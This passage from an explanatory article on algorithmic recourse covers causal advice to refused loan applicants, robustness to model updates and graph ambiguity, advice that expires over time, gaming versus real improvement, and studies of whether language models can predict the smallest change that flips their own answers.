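The other makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It uses the average outcome of the action among people who match the applicant on every feature that the action leaves alone. This requires only the graph and the absence of hidden common causes, but it ignores information specific to the applicant, such as her $2,500 remainder in the salary example. People who raise their salary to $s$ then have average savings of $0.3s$ and an average score of $2.5s$, so a salary of $90,000 gives an even chance of approval, compared with the $85,000 that was certain to work for her. The remainders in the simulated data for that example had a standard deviation of $2,500, so a 98% chance requires a salary of $100,000.

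The researchers tested both approaches on a simulated loan population with seven features. They had written the true equations, so they could check whether advice worked. These results are for a lender whose model was a logistic regression. Cost is the size of the action relative to the range of each feature.

| How the method predicts consequences | Advice that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
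| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| One set of linear equations, treated as true | 19% | 15.4 |
| One set of flexible equations, treated as true | 41% | 15.6 |
| Many possible equations, individual outcome | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average over similar people (neural networks) | 94% | 23.7 |

The methods that relied on a single estimate recommended actions of nearly the right size but usually failed. The successful action that takes the least effort is exactly on the decision boundary, so a small error in the predicted consequences is enough to miss it. The gap in reliability was much smaller for other lending models. The single estimates worked 80% and 87% of the time with a neural network, and 94% and 92% with a random forest. The individual and group methods were more reliable, but their actions took about 14% and 50% more effort. In a separate test where the unobserved factors were not simply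 additive, the group method did best and was the only method without the true equations that succeeded every time.

The choice between the individual and group methods depends partly on the unobserved factors. Karimi and colleagues suggest the individual method if these factors mostly describe the person, and the group method if they describe circumstances that may change before the next application. Often they are a mixture. Plečko and colleagues illustrate this with a student who fails an exam and resits it two weeks later. Attending office hours adds one point, the pass mark is 1, and the rest of the score depends on ability, stress and sleep. She skipped office hours the first time and scored 0. If all the unobserved factors stay the same, attending will raise her score to exactly 1, so she is certain to pass. If her ability stays the same but her stress and sleep can change before the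 resit, her chance of passing is one half.

They propose measuring how much carries over by following the same people from one application to the next. A lender that did this could also tell the two training-course models apart, if U mostly stays with the person. Without such records, a lender can only try several values for how much carries over and see how much the advice changes. Plečko and colleagues had real credit data on 10,459 applicants but had to simulate the second applications.

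### Where the graph comes from

Karimi and colleagues thought that experts could often draw the causal graph. They considered a known graph with no hidden common causes the minimum one must assume to reason about causes from such records. Much recent work still starts from a graph that somebody supplies. Plečko and colleagues sorted ten credit features into five groups and assumed that each group influences all the later ones. The algorithms in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also need the strength of every effect as an input.

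The graph matters as much as the equations. The lender's records show only that salary and savings rise together. If the arrow ran from savings to salary, the applicant's $10,000 raise would leave her savings at $25,000 and her score at 210,000, and the lender would refuse her. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* that several graphs usually fit the same data equally well, with some arrows pointing in opposite directions. In their mortgage example, nobody can tell from the data whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The smallest change that works under each graph fails under the other, but a slightly larger one, which sets both savings and debt, works under both.

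Their method fits equations to every candidate graph and searches for the smallest action that succeeds under all of them. Sometimes no such action exists. If the model uses only savings and the applicant can change only her salary, a single graph with the arrow from savings to salary rules out every action. Li and colleagues therefore also tried a looser version that lets the action fail under some graphs.

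The looser version helped fewer people in the hardest test, which had 20 features, 20 candidate graphs and 1,000 refused applicants. When an action had to succeed under every graph, the method found one for 341 people, and it worked for 251 of them. When an action could fail under four of the graphs, the method found one for 436 people, but it worked for only 184. All 436 recommendations had passed a fresh check against the fitted models, but the check could not detect the failures because the true graph could be among the four that the method was allowed to ignore.

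Even the strict version relies on someone supplying the right set of graphs and on the absence of hidden common causes. If family wealth raised both salaries and savings, for example, a raise would bring less extra saving than the records suggest. Measuring success requires the true equations, so Li and colleagues could do it only in simulated populations.

Uncertainty about the graph matters much less to people who can directly change what the model rewards. In a simulated loan study with eight candidate graphs, the strict method found an action for 92% of refused applicants when they could add to their savings directly, and nearly all of those actions worked. When applicants could change only their education, income or loan amount, it found an action for 2%.

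## If a person makes exactly the recommended change, will the decision change?

Suppose the applicant from the first example raises her income from £30,000 to £45,000, keeps her debts at £10,000 and applies again. If the bank still uses the same rule (income minus twice the debt, with a cut-off of 25), she scores exactly 25 and gets the loan. She has no points to spare, because a search for the smallest change stops as soon as the decision flips. If her income then falls slightly, her debt rises slightly or the bank makes its rule slightly stricter, she could be refused again.

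### How much margin would protect her?

If her raise comes to £14,800, or her debts rise by £100, she scores 24.8 and the bank refuses her. The bank also refuses her if she makes exactly the recommended change but it has meanwhile raised the weight on debt from 2 to 2.05, which gives her a score of 24.5.

If the bank changes its weights $w$ by small amounts $\delta$, the score of a record $x'$ changes by $\delta \cdot x'$, the sum of each feature times the change in its weight. A record on the boundary fails whenever that sum is negative. If updates lower scores as often as they raise them, a person who made exactly the smallest recommended change will be rejected after an update about half the time.

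A margin prevents this. If no weight moves by more than $\epsilon$, the score can't fall by more than $\epsilon$ times the total size of the features, so the advice is safe as long as

$$w \cdot x' - \epsilon \sum_i |x'_i| \ \ge\ \text{cut-off}.$$

With an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, the applicant needs 0.95 × income − 2.05 × 10 to reach 25, which takes an income of about £47,900 and a raise 19% larger than the smallest one that flips the decision. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, she needs about £51,100, and the raise is 41% larger. If the bank keeps its rule, she would have got the loan without the extra money.

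### Doing part of it, or something slightly different

People also miss their targets. If her final score is equally likely to be above or below her target, aiming for 25 gives her an even chance of reaching it. If her misses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, she has to aim for an income of about £48,300 to have a 95% chance.

Zhou (2023), in *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations*, studied people who do part of what the advice asks, reapply, and get new advice. They might pay down two credit cards out of four because they can't afford more, or hope that a raise of $800 will be enough when the advice was $1,000. Suppose our applicant gets to £39,000 and reapplies. She is now six points short. A method that always finds the smallest change will recommend £45,000 again, so her total effort is what she expected. Zhou proved that this holds whenever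 a method returns the approved record that takes the least effort to reach, if effort is measured in percentiles.

Many methods search at random, though, and might now tell her to pay off £3,000 of debt. In units of typical variation, her first step was a change of 0.75 and the second would add another 0.75, for a total of 1.5, compared with 1.25 for the original advice. In the worst case the advice keeps switching and she never gets the loan. But if a method aims well past the boundary, someone who does most of what it recommends may already qualify. Zhou ran three methods on two financial datasets and found different mixtures of these effects. The exact smallest change therefore leaves little margin, but it stays the same while a person works towards it.

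Applicants may also read more into the advice than it contains. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account who learns that she needs a balance of $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, which would bring her to that balance at 34. She assumes the advice will still hold when she is older and earns more, but with a complicated model it may not.

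Günther and colleagues propose that lenders give a range for each feature instead of a single value. They call a recommended record stable if each feature lies strictly between a lower and an upper limit and the model approves every record within those limits. For our applicant, an income of £45,000 with debts of £10,000 is not stable, because any such range would include slightly lower incomes, which the bank refuses. An income of £48,000 with the same debts is stable. The bank could tell her that it would approve any income above £47,000 with any debt below £11,000.

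Their sample card comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. The applicant should save 100 Deutschmarks, and the advice holds as long as her savings stay above that amount and she doesn't open a checking account. Changes to her housing or other loans won't affect the advice, but a new job or another dependant might. Few applicants would have guessed the condition about the checking account. The card applies only to the lender's current model.

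### When the bank changes its model

A bank can change its rule without learning anything new. Suppose nearly all its past applicants had savings of 30% of their income. A rule that approves incomes from £45,000 and a rule that approves savings from £13,500 would give almost the same decisions for those applicants, so the bank could switch between them at its next refit with no loss of accuracy. Someone who has just reached £45,000 but has had no time to save passes the first rule and fails the second. The bank couldn't tell from its records which rule was right about her, because they contained hardly anyone like her. Advice to change only one feature can easily put people in that position.

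*A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) found a similar effect in trained models. The researchers kept each model's internal representation of the data fixed and changed only the last step, which turns that representation into a decision. This left predictive performance largely unchanged but systematically altered how hard it was to flip a decision. Flipping was easiest for records close to the decision boundary with many records of the desired class nearby.

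New data moves the boundary further. People who follow the advice can change the data, and where places are limited the cut-off can rise as other applicants improve, as Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues describe in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025). Lenders also change the data by correcting errors, collecting newer records and moving into new areas. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju reported in 2020 that such shifts readily invalidate advice from the standard methods.

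Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed the first method designed to withstand them. Theirs is a min-max problem, in which one party picks the advice and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst model update:

$$\min_{x'' \in \mathcal{A}} \ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ \ell\big(f_{w+\delta}(x''), 1\big) + \lambda\, c(x, x'')$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of records the person could reach, $\Delta$ is the set of updates the method guards against, $\ell$ is a penalty for falling short of a yes, and $c$ is the cost of the change. The number $\lambda$ now multiplies the cost, so a larger $\lambda$ gives lower-cost but riskier advice. The algorithm finds the update that most damages the current recommendation, adjusts the recommendation to repair it, and repeats until the result stops changing. In the tests on real data, the researchers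 put the features on a common scale and limited $\delta$ to at most 0.1.

They trained one model on each original dataset and generated advice from it. Then they trained a second model on changed data and checked how much of the advice still worked. The table gives their results for logistic regression, with the average total change across the scaled features in brackets.

| What changed | Ustun and colleagues' exact solver | Wachter and colleagues' search | Robust advice |
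|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected errors in German credit data | 53% (0.85) | 54% (1.02) | 94% (3.13) |
| Later period, small-business loans in California | 16% (1.50) | 31% (3.57) | 98% (3.14) |
| Another school, Portuguese student records | 43% (5.29) | 29% (8.37) | 67% (10.88) |

After the German corrections, advice from the two ordinary methods worked about half the time, as one would expect when advice takes people only as far as the decision boundary and the boundary then moves in no particular direction. The methods did worse in the other two tests, probably because the boundary moved against the people who had followed the advice.

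Robust advice required changes between two and nearly four times as large as the exact solver's. But a large change isn't enough to make advice robust. On the business loans, the 2017 search recommended bigger changes than the robust method did, and its advice survived less than a third as often. The change must go in a direction that the update doesn't penalize. Karimi and colleagues' causal method also did well on the German data, where 93% of its advice survived, but the changes it recommended averaged 4.73 in size.

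For a neural network, the robust method uses a straight-line approximation of the network around the person's record. On the business loans and the student records, 97% of its recommendations still worked on the new network. On the German data, only 78% worked even on the original network, and 72% worked on the new one. Upadhyay and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how much larger the method's recommended changes can be, but it is too loose to be very reassuring. At 95% confidence, one of its terms is already about 1.2 times the distance between the two most different records in the data.

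Part of the extra effort comes from how the method chooses its worst case. The search isn't guaranteed to find the least demanding robust advice, a problem that *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) set out to solve within the same framework. The set of possible updates in that framework can include models that perform very differently on the actual data. A person who follows the advice is then making extra changes to guard against some models that no sensible lender would use.

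### Advice that takes years to follow

Advice can stop working even if the bank never changes its model. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who is advised to earn a degree after a lender refuses her. By the time she graduates, the rest of her record has changed. The same happens to our applicant if her raise to £45,000 takes three years and her debts grow by £500 a year. She then has debts of £11,500 and scores 22. The safer target of £47,900 would give her 2.9 points of slack, but the growing debt would use that up before the three years are over.

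De Toni and colleagues modelled each feature as depending on past values, other features and new random events. Causal recourse infers a person's unobserved factors from their record, but the record doesn't yet include future events. They proved that unless the world is deterministic, nobody can find the optimal action for a particular person in advance. They also proved that allowing for uncertainty about the person's present record doesn't solve the problem when there is a trend. In their simulations, existing methods, including robust ones, failed more often as the trend got stronger.

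Their algorithm forecasts how the features will develop and looks for an action that should work for similar people on the date they expect to finish it, so the quality of the advice depends on how accurate the forecast is. A simpler precaution, which needs no forecast, is for the lender to promise in writing to honour its advice until a certain date.

### Asking a language model for its own smallest change

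A language model's decision boundary is harder to find than a scoring rule's, and the model's own account of it is often wrong. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* tested seven models on three tasks: whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible records, so the researchers could collect a model's decision on every one and find the nearest record that flipped it. They asked each model to alter a record so that its own answer would change, and in a separate run asked for the smallest alteration that would do so. These are averages over the seven models:

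| Task | Any change: flipped the answer | Any change: overshoot | Smallest change: flipped the answer | Smallest change: exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 13% | 36% | 18% |
| House prices | 96% | 36% | 20% | 12% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 36% | 27% | 14% |

Overshoot is how much further the successful alterations went than they needed to, as a share of the greatest distance between any two records. Models avoided failure by making larger changes than necessary. To get a house's price over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave it the maximum size and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors in 46% of cases. This flipped the answer, but such an extreme change reveals little about how the model prices houses. When asked for the smallest change, o3 flipped its answer 50%, 40% and 32% of the time on the three tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so 67% of the time on income but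 only 18% on house prices.

An unstable boundary did not cause the failures, since 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed alterations on the income task also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The reasoning models could measure distance almost perfectly. But in a sample of 30 written reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer to the altered record, and it often discussed the boundary as though it belonged to another model. Telling it to predict its own answer raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%. The researchers suggest that training gives models no reason to learn how they would answer in a separate conversation.

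Later tests on text found higher success rates. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to edit film reviews and short factual statements. The smallest Llama model flipped its verdict on 3% of the reviews, and the largest Qwen model did so on 94%. Success rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. These findings are compatible with the earlier result, because replacing "dull" with "engaging" takes a review far past any boundary. The researchers measured how much of the text survived, which doesn't show whether a smaller edit would have worked. The same trade-off appeared when the largest Qwen model had to name the decisive words before editing. Its edits to reviews became smaller, but they flipped the verdict only 83% of the time.

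Medical questions were harder. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 exam questions and asked for the smallest realistic change to each case that would make a particular other answer correct. Only 25% of the attempts succeeded. In one successful attempt, MedGemma 27B doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. GPT-4o mini failed on another question when it changed a patient from a man to a woman and gave the same answer as before. MedGemma did best, with 63%, although it answered 87% of the original questions correctly. The 25% is rough because GPT-4o mini judged whether most of the changes were realistic, including many of its own. MedGemma judged the rest, and no clinician checked the results. It may also have been impossible to reach some of the requested answers with a small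 change.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that a model's answer to text it had edited depended heavily on whether its original answer and the instructions for the edit were still in the conversation. A refused applicant would normally reapply in a new conversation, so a tester needs to check that the edit works there.

A model that is poor at finding the smallest change that flips its decision can still give useful information about how it decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to explain their answers. Five other models then predicted how each would answer a similar case that differed in one or two features. Reading the explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got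 the answer wrong.

Mayne and colleagues also found that models' own explanations were more helpful than those from other models that had given the same answer, and inferred that models have some private knowledge of themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of this. They trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and this skill carried over to kinds of prompts not in the training data. But a different model trained on the same evidence predicted just as well. The studies differ too much to settle the matter, since one used free-form explanations from large models and the other used yes-or-no predictions from two models with 8 billion parameters.

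Training may help explanations stay accurate after model updates, which often invalidate ordinary advice. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model on explanations of its earlier behaviour while keeping its behaviour close to the original, though it still drifted slightly. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. When its behaviour was not kept close to the original, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

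Anyone who can run the model can test a change instead of relying on the model's own prediction of its effect. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had models revise their edits over several rounds, using feedback such as the model's confidence in its answer. This balanced flipping the answer and keeping the edit small better than three earlier methods did. A lender could refine advice for a refused applicant this way, but the closer the advice gets to the smallest change that works, the more it needs a safety margin.

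## Does a changed decision mean the person's case has improved?

Suppose our applicant borrows £7,500 from her sister and uses it to pay off most of her debts. The bank's records now show an income of £30,000 and debts of £2,500, so she scores exactly 25 and gets the loan. The advice passed every test so far, since she could follow it and doing so flipped the decision. But she owes as much as before, the bank can't see what she owes her sister, and she is no more likely to repay.

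König and colleagues call an action gaming when it changes the model's prediction but not the outcome being predicted, so the person is accepted without any improvement in their case. This definition does not depend on motive, so someone who follows a lender's letter in good faith can game its model without knowing it.

### Cough drops and automatic commits

In their main example, a hospital admits visitors who have no recent test certificate only if a model judges that they are probably free of Covid. The model uses whether each visitor is vaccinated and whether they have symptoms. Half of the simulated visitors are vaccinated. Of these, 91% are free of Covid, compared with 9% of the unvaccinated, and symptoms match infection in 95% of visitors. The researchers trained a logistic regression on 2,000 such visitors. The table compares the model's estimates with the true shares that the equations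 imply.

| Visitor | Model's estimate that they are free of Covid | True share free of Covid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated, no symptoms | 99% | 99.5% | Admitted |
| Unvaccinated, no symptoms | 69% | 65% | Admitted |
| Vaccinated, symptoms | 35% | 35% | Refused |
| Unvaccinated, symptoms | 1% | 0.5% | Refused |

The model admits all visitors without symptoms and refuses the rest. The example sets the cost of hiding symptoms at 0.1 and the cost of vaccination at 0.5, so the lowest-cost way for any refused visitor to get in is to take cough drops. Causal recourse takes into account that vaccination also tends to prevent symptoms, but it gives the same advice because hiding them has a fifth of the cost. The model is right about roughly 95% of visitors at first. Cough drops don't cure Covid, so when refused visitors come back with their symptoms hidden, the model is right only about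 the roughly 5% who had symptoms but no Covid.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for a software engineering job. The model has learned that invited applicants often have a master's degree or a busy profile on GitHub, a website where programmers publish their code. A refused applicant could therefore earn the degree or make more commits (recorded changes to code). The degree is a cause feature because studying for it teaches software engineering. The number of commits is an effect feature because skilled programmers tend to make more of them. Some tools make commits automatically every day, and using one raises the applicant's score without teaching them anything.

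A feature can also predict the target without being its cause or its effect. In König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, an insurer's model uses whether a car is a minivan to predict risk. Defensive drivers tend to choose minivans, but the insurer can't observe how defensively someone drives. A reckless driver who buys a minivan gets a better prediction but still drives recklessly. Avasarala and colleagues mention a similar case in lending, where people open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores.

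The hospital could make gaming pointless by ignoring symptoms and relying on vaccination alone, but its accuracy would fall from 95% to 91%. König and colleagues therefore kept the useful but gameable features in the model and changed the advice instead.

### Advice that has to change the target

The 2021 paper proposed "meaningful" recourse, which must change both the prediction and the target. Computing it requires knowing every causal equation, and the features must determine the target perfectly. The paper also proposed a less demanding version that still searches for actions that get the person accepted, but allows only actions on features that cause the target. This rules out cough drops without requiring an equation for infection, but it guarantees improvement only if the model never makes mistakes.

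The 2022 method, improvement-focused recourse, works with probabilities instead. Let $Y$ be 1 if the target is in its good state (the visitor is free of Covid, the borrower repays) and 0 otherwise, and let $Y^A$ be its value after an intervention $A$. The improvement confidence of $A$ is

$$\gamma(A) = P(Y^A = 1 \mid \text{what is known about the person}).$$

The person or the lender chooses a level, say 95%, and the method solves this problem:

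minimise cost$(A; x)$ over the feasible interventions $A$, subject to $\gamma(A) \ge$ the chosen level.

König and colleagues drop the condition that $f(x^A)$ must be a yes, arguing that keeping it would be either redundant or wrong. If improving always leads to acceptance, the condition changes nothing. Otherwise, it could rule out an easier way to improve only because the model is bad at recognizing that improvement.

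As with causal recourse, $\gamma$ has an individual version and a subgroup version. The individual version needs the full causal equations. The unvaccinated visitor's Covid status is unobserved, so the method averages over both possibilities, weighted by the model's estimate of each. Given her symptoms, she almost certainly has Covid. In the researchers' equations, an unobserved factor reverses the usual effect of vaccination for 9% of people, but an infected, unvaccinated person is not one of them. Vaccination would therefore have kept her free of Covid, and the individual confidence is 99.5%.

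The subgroup version again compares her with people who match her on the features the action can't affect. Vaccination affects symptoms, so the method can't match on them and compares her with the whole population, which gives a confidence of 91%. If the hospital also knew her postcode, the method would compare her with people in the same area.

Either way, getting vaccinated won't get her in to see a patient this afternoon, although it lowers her risk on later visits. The cough drops would get her in today.

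### Why the method recommends only causes

Every action adds a penalty, and changing a feature that doesn't cause the target can't improve the target. The set of actions that reaches the required confidence with the smallest total penalty therefore never includes such a change. This excludes the cough drops, the automatic commits and the minivan without an explicit ban.

An accurate model also stays accurate when people act on causes, provided there are no hidden common causes. If the hospital vaccinated people at random, a vaccinated visitor without symptoms would still have a 99.5% chance of being free of Covid, because vaccination works the same way whoever arranges it. But if the hospital handed out cough drops at random, the absence of symptoms would become a much weaker sign of health.

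This makes it possible to turn a promise about improvement into one about acceptance. König and colleagues proved that, for suitable models, the average score of people who carry out the action equals the improvement confidence $\gamma$. Let $t$ be the score that gets a person accepted and $\eta$ the share who reach it. Those who are accepted score at most 1, and the rest score at most $t$, so

$$\gamma \le \eta \cdot 1 + (1 - \eta)\, t, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \eta \ge \frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}.$$

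With a confidence of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, the chance of acceptance is at least 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. At the same confidence, this lower bound falls to 0.75 when the threshold is 0.8, and to zero when it is 0.95. A lender that approves only near-certain repayers could therefore recommend real improvement and still refuse many of the people who achieve it.

An ordinary accurate model is enough for the subgroup version. The individual version needs a model that also uses the person's old record and the action they took, because the old record can contain information that the new one lacks. A lender would need to build this second model for returning applicants. In the experiments, ordinary models accepted people who followed the individual advice about as often, but König and colleagues had no proof that they would.

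### What the experiments found

König and colleagues compared minimal-change explanations, causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse on four simulated populations, with 10 runs of 200 people each. Two populations have three abstract features. In one, all three features cause the target, and in the other, one feature is an effect of the target. The third consists of programmers whose experience and degrees cause their skill, which produces GitHub activity. The fourth is modelled on a real Covid screening tool and includes vaccinations, population density, fever and fatigue.

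The table gives results for the individual versions with a required confidence of 95%, which means confidence of acceptance for causal recourse and confidence of improvement for improvement-focused recourse. "Refitted models" are models the researchers retrained on the same kind of data, before anyone had followed any advice.

| Population | Advice | Improved | Accepted by the original model | Accepted by refitted models | Average cost |
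|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three causes | Minimal change | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| | Causal | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| Two causes, one effect | Minimal change | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.28 |
| | Causal | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.18 |
| | Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.32 |
| Programmers | Minimal change | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| | Causal | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
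| | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid screening | Minimal change | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| | Causal | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

Among the programmers, minimal-change explanations and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as more commits. The model accepted everyone who made these changes, but none of them became skilled. Improvement-focused recourse told people to get a degree or more experience. When every feature was a cause, so that gaming was impossible, minimal-change explanations and causal recourse still left about half the people short of the target, because they take people only to a score of 0.5, and about half the people with that score are in the good state.

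In every population König and colleagues studied, refitted models accepted most of the people who had followed advice aimed at acceptance. In the Covid population they accepted nearly all of them, presumably because any accurate model there relies on symptoms. König and colleagues nevertheless write that refitted models are unlikely to accept such people. Retraining on people who had already taken the cough drops would be a harder test.

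The improvement-focused advice for programmers took about a hundred times as much effort as causal recourse, but that ratio depends on effort values the researchers made up, such as counting one step up in education or one unit of experience as equal to 50,000 commits. In the population with one effect feature, at a required confidence of 75%, improvement-focused advice took slightly less effort than causal recourse (2.16 against 2.28), and 77% of people improved, compared with 25% under causal recourse. Improving is therefore sometimes no harder than gaming the model, but searching for the smallest change can't identify those cases.

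The subgroup version overstated people's chances of improving. In the Covid population, only 61% of people improved when the stated probability was 75%, and 90% when it was 95%. The method compares a refused person with everyone who shares her unaffected features, including people the model had already accepted, who tend to be better off in ways the comparison ignores. Anyone who quotes such a probability to a refused applicant would need to correct for this. All these results also assume the causal knowledge is correct, because the researchers took it from the equations that generated the data.

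### Why a refused person might prefer to game

A job applicant who can buy a tool that makes commits has little reason to spend two years on a master's degree if both lead to an interview. König and colleagues give two reasons not to recommend such a shortcut. An employer that promises to honour the recommendation makes what they call a "binding commitment to misclassification", since it has to accept people it knows to be unqualified. Without that promise, the applicant may spend effort on something that the next model ignores, whereas any accurate model will recognize real improvement.

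The strength of the second reply depends on the numbers. In the programming experiment, the refitted models rejected about a third of the people who had followed causal recourse, but following it took a hundredth of the effort of really improving. Many people would take that risk, and they could make a few more commits if it went wrong. The reply is much stronger in lending, where the applicant has her own reasons to care whether she can repay. If our applicant gets the loan by moving debt to her sister, she has a new repayment to make each month and no more money to make it with.

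Gaming also harms other people. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, point out that gaming wastes effort that people could have used productively and makes the system less informative. The institution then has to screen people further or make worse decisions. A bank, for example, might refuse some applicants who would have repaid. This is a good reason for the bank not to recommend gaming, but it doesn't mean the person should bear the full burden of avoiding it, especially if the bank chose features that are easy to game.

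### When the evaluation is at fault

Gaming can also correct an injustice. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023) imagine a competent law graduate from a modest background who applies to an elite firm. The firm values familiarity with golf because it is associated with the social class of its current staff. She takes golf lessons, at her interview discusses a recent tournament, and gets the job. She still lacks the background the firm wanted, so the firm would see this as gaming. Laufer and colleagues see it as pushing back against an unjust criterion.

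Their model accounts for this by adding society as a third party, alongside the evaluator and the person evaluated. It classifies each state a person could be in by four yes-or-no facts: whether society values it, whether the evaluator wants it, whether it passes the test and whether the person can reach it. The golf-playing graduate is in one of the 16 possible combinations, a state that society values, that passes the test and that she could reach, but that the firm did not want. A model with only two parties would treat her lessons as a problem to prevent.

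König and colleagues accept the general point, noting in a footnote that gaming isn't necessarily bad and may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task. But their method takes the target as given, so it can't detect that the task is questionable. If the firm's target were sharing the social background of its current lawyers, golf lessons would not change the graduate's background, and the method would find no action to recommend to her.

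Cofone and Strandburg define gaming more narrowly than König and colleagues, as socially undesirable behaviour that wins people outcomes they don't deserve. This excludes acting to avoid an unjustified refusal. The difference matters for refused hospital visitors who have symptoms but no Covid. If they take cough drops, the prediction changes but whether they have Covid does not. König and colleagues would count this as gaming, but Cofone and Strandburg would not, because it leads the hospital to the right decision. Advice on improvement can't help these visitors, since they have no infection to avoid. They need a way to contest the decision.

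Cofone and Strandburg are also suspicious of institutions that complain about gaming, because the complaint gives them an excuse to keep a biased or badly designed system secret. In an earlier article, *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), they argued that people can game a system in only a narrow range of situations, even when they know a lot about it. Whether they can depends partly on how closely the features track what the institution should care about and how easily people can alter them. Income does well on both counts, since it is hard to show the bank a higher salary without earning one, while commits track skill only loosely and are easy to produce. The risk of gaming would therefore be a poor excuse for a bank to refuse to explain a decision based on income.

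### When nobody can say what the target is

Repayment is a clear target, but skill, merit and suitability are much vaguer, and Laufer and colleagues note that institutions routinely turn such concepts into numbers. A student who practises test-taking strategies instead of learning the material is gaming if the target is knowledge of the material. But if the target is success at a university that examines students in the same way, the practice may well improve the student's case.

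In hiring, whether an action counts as improvement or gaming can depend on the choice of target. The company in the GitHub example trains its model on records of whom it invited to interviews. If recruiters chose candidates partly by looking at GitHub profiles, then commits were one cause of the invitations. A method with "would have been invited" as its target would class commits as a cause feature and could recommend making more of them. The same action is gaming if the target is programming skill, which the company probably never measured in the people it turned away.

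König and colleagues rightly list vague targets among the open problems that may harm any kind of recourse, but the problem doesn't affect every kind equally. A lender can compute minimal-change explanations and causal recourse without defining the target, while improvement-focused recourse needs a definition first. This requirement makes improvement-focused recourse harder to use in hiring and admissions, but it also forces an employer to decide what it is trying to predict, which it should do anyway.

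### When the causes are unknown

Improvement-focused recourse requires everything that causal recourse does, plus knowledge of where the target belongs in the causal graph. König and colleagues admit that such graphs are rarely available. But they argue, much as Karimi and colleagues do, that nobody can guide action without causal knowledge, and they are cautiously optimistic that research will make it easier to obtain.

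The reply doesn't restore the method's guarantees. A lender that gets the causes wrong will give bad advice, and because improvement-focused advice takes more effort to follow, people lose more when it is wrong.

The individual version also has the same problem as the two training-course models, which fitted the same data but predicted different results for the same person. In the hospital example, the 99.5% confidence in vaccination depended on assuming that an unobserved factor reverses the effect of vaccination for some people. Exactly the same data can come from equations in which vaccination never harms anyone and people differ only in how easily they catch Covid. With those equations, the confidence for the same visitor falls to about 90%. If she had asked for 95%, vaccination would be recommended under the first set of equations but not the second.

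A feature can also be both a cause and an effect. Skilled programmers make more commits, and someone who writes code every day becomes more skilled. The graph can't contain loops, so whoever draws it must choose one direction. If the arrow runs only from skill to commits, the method will never recommend practice, though practice may be the easiest way for the applicant to really improve. If it runs the other way, the method may recommend commits without distinguishing those that took work from those a tool produced. König and colleagues mention causal loops as another unsolved problem. The remedy here may be to record different facts, such as completed projects that someone has checked. The 2021 paper likewise recommended that institutions try to observe causes.

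### Learning from earlier applicants

A bank could learn which advice helps by tracking the people who follow it. *Algorithmic Recourse for Long-Term Improvement* (Kanamori, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this without a causal graph. Refused applicants arrive one at a time, and the system recommends an action to each. Some decline because the action is too demanding. The bank lends to those who carry it out, observes whether they repay, and uses these outcomes to choose advice for later applicants.

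The researchers treat this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines has to divide plays between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Here each machine is a piece of advice, and it pays out when a person both follows it and improves. Kanamori and colleagues model the chance of this as

$$\underbrace{e^{-\nu\, c(a \mid x)}}_{\text{person follows the advice}} \times \underbrace{P(Y = 1 \mid X = x + a)}_{\text{target is good afterwards}},$$

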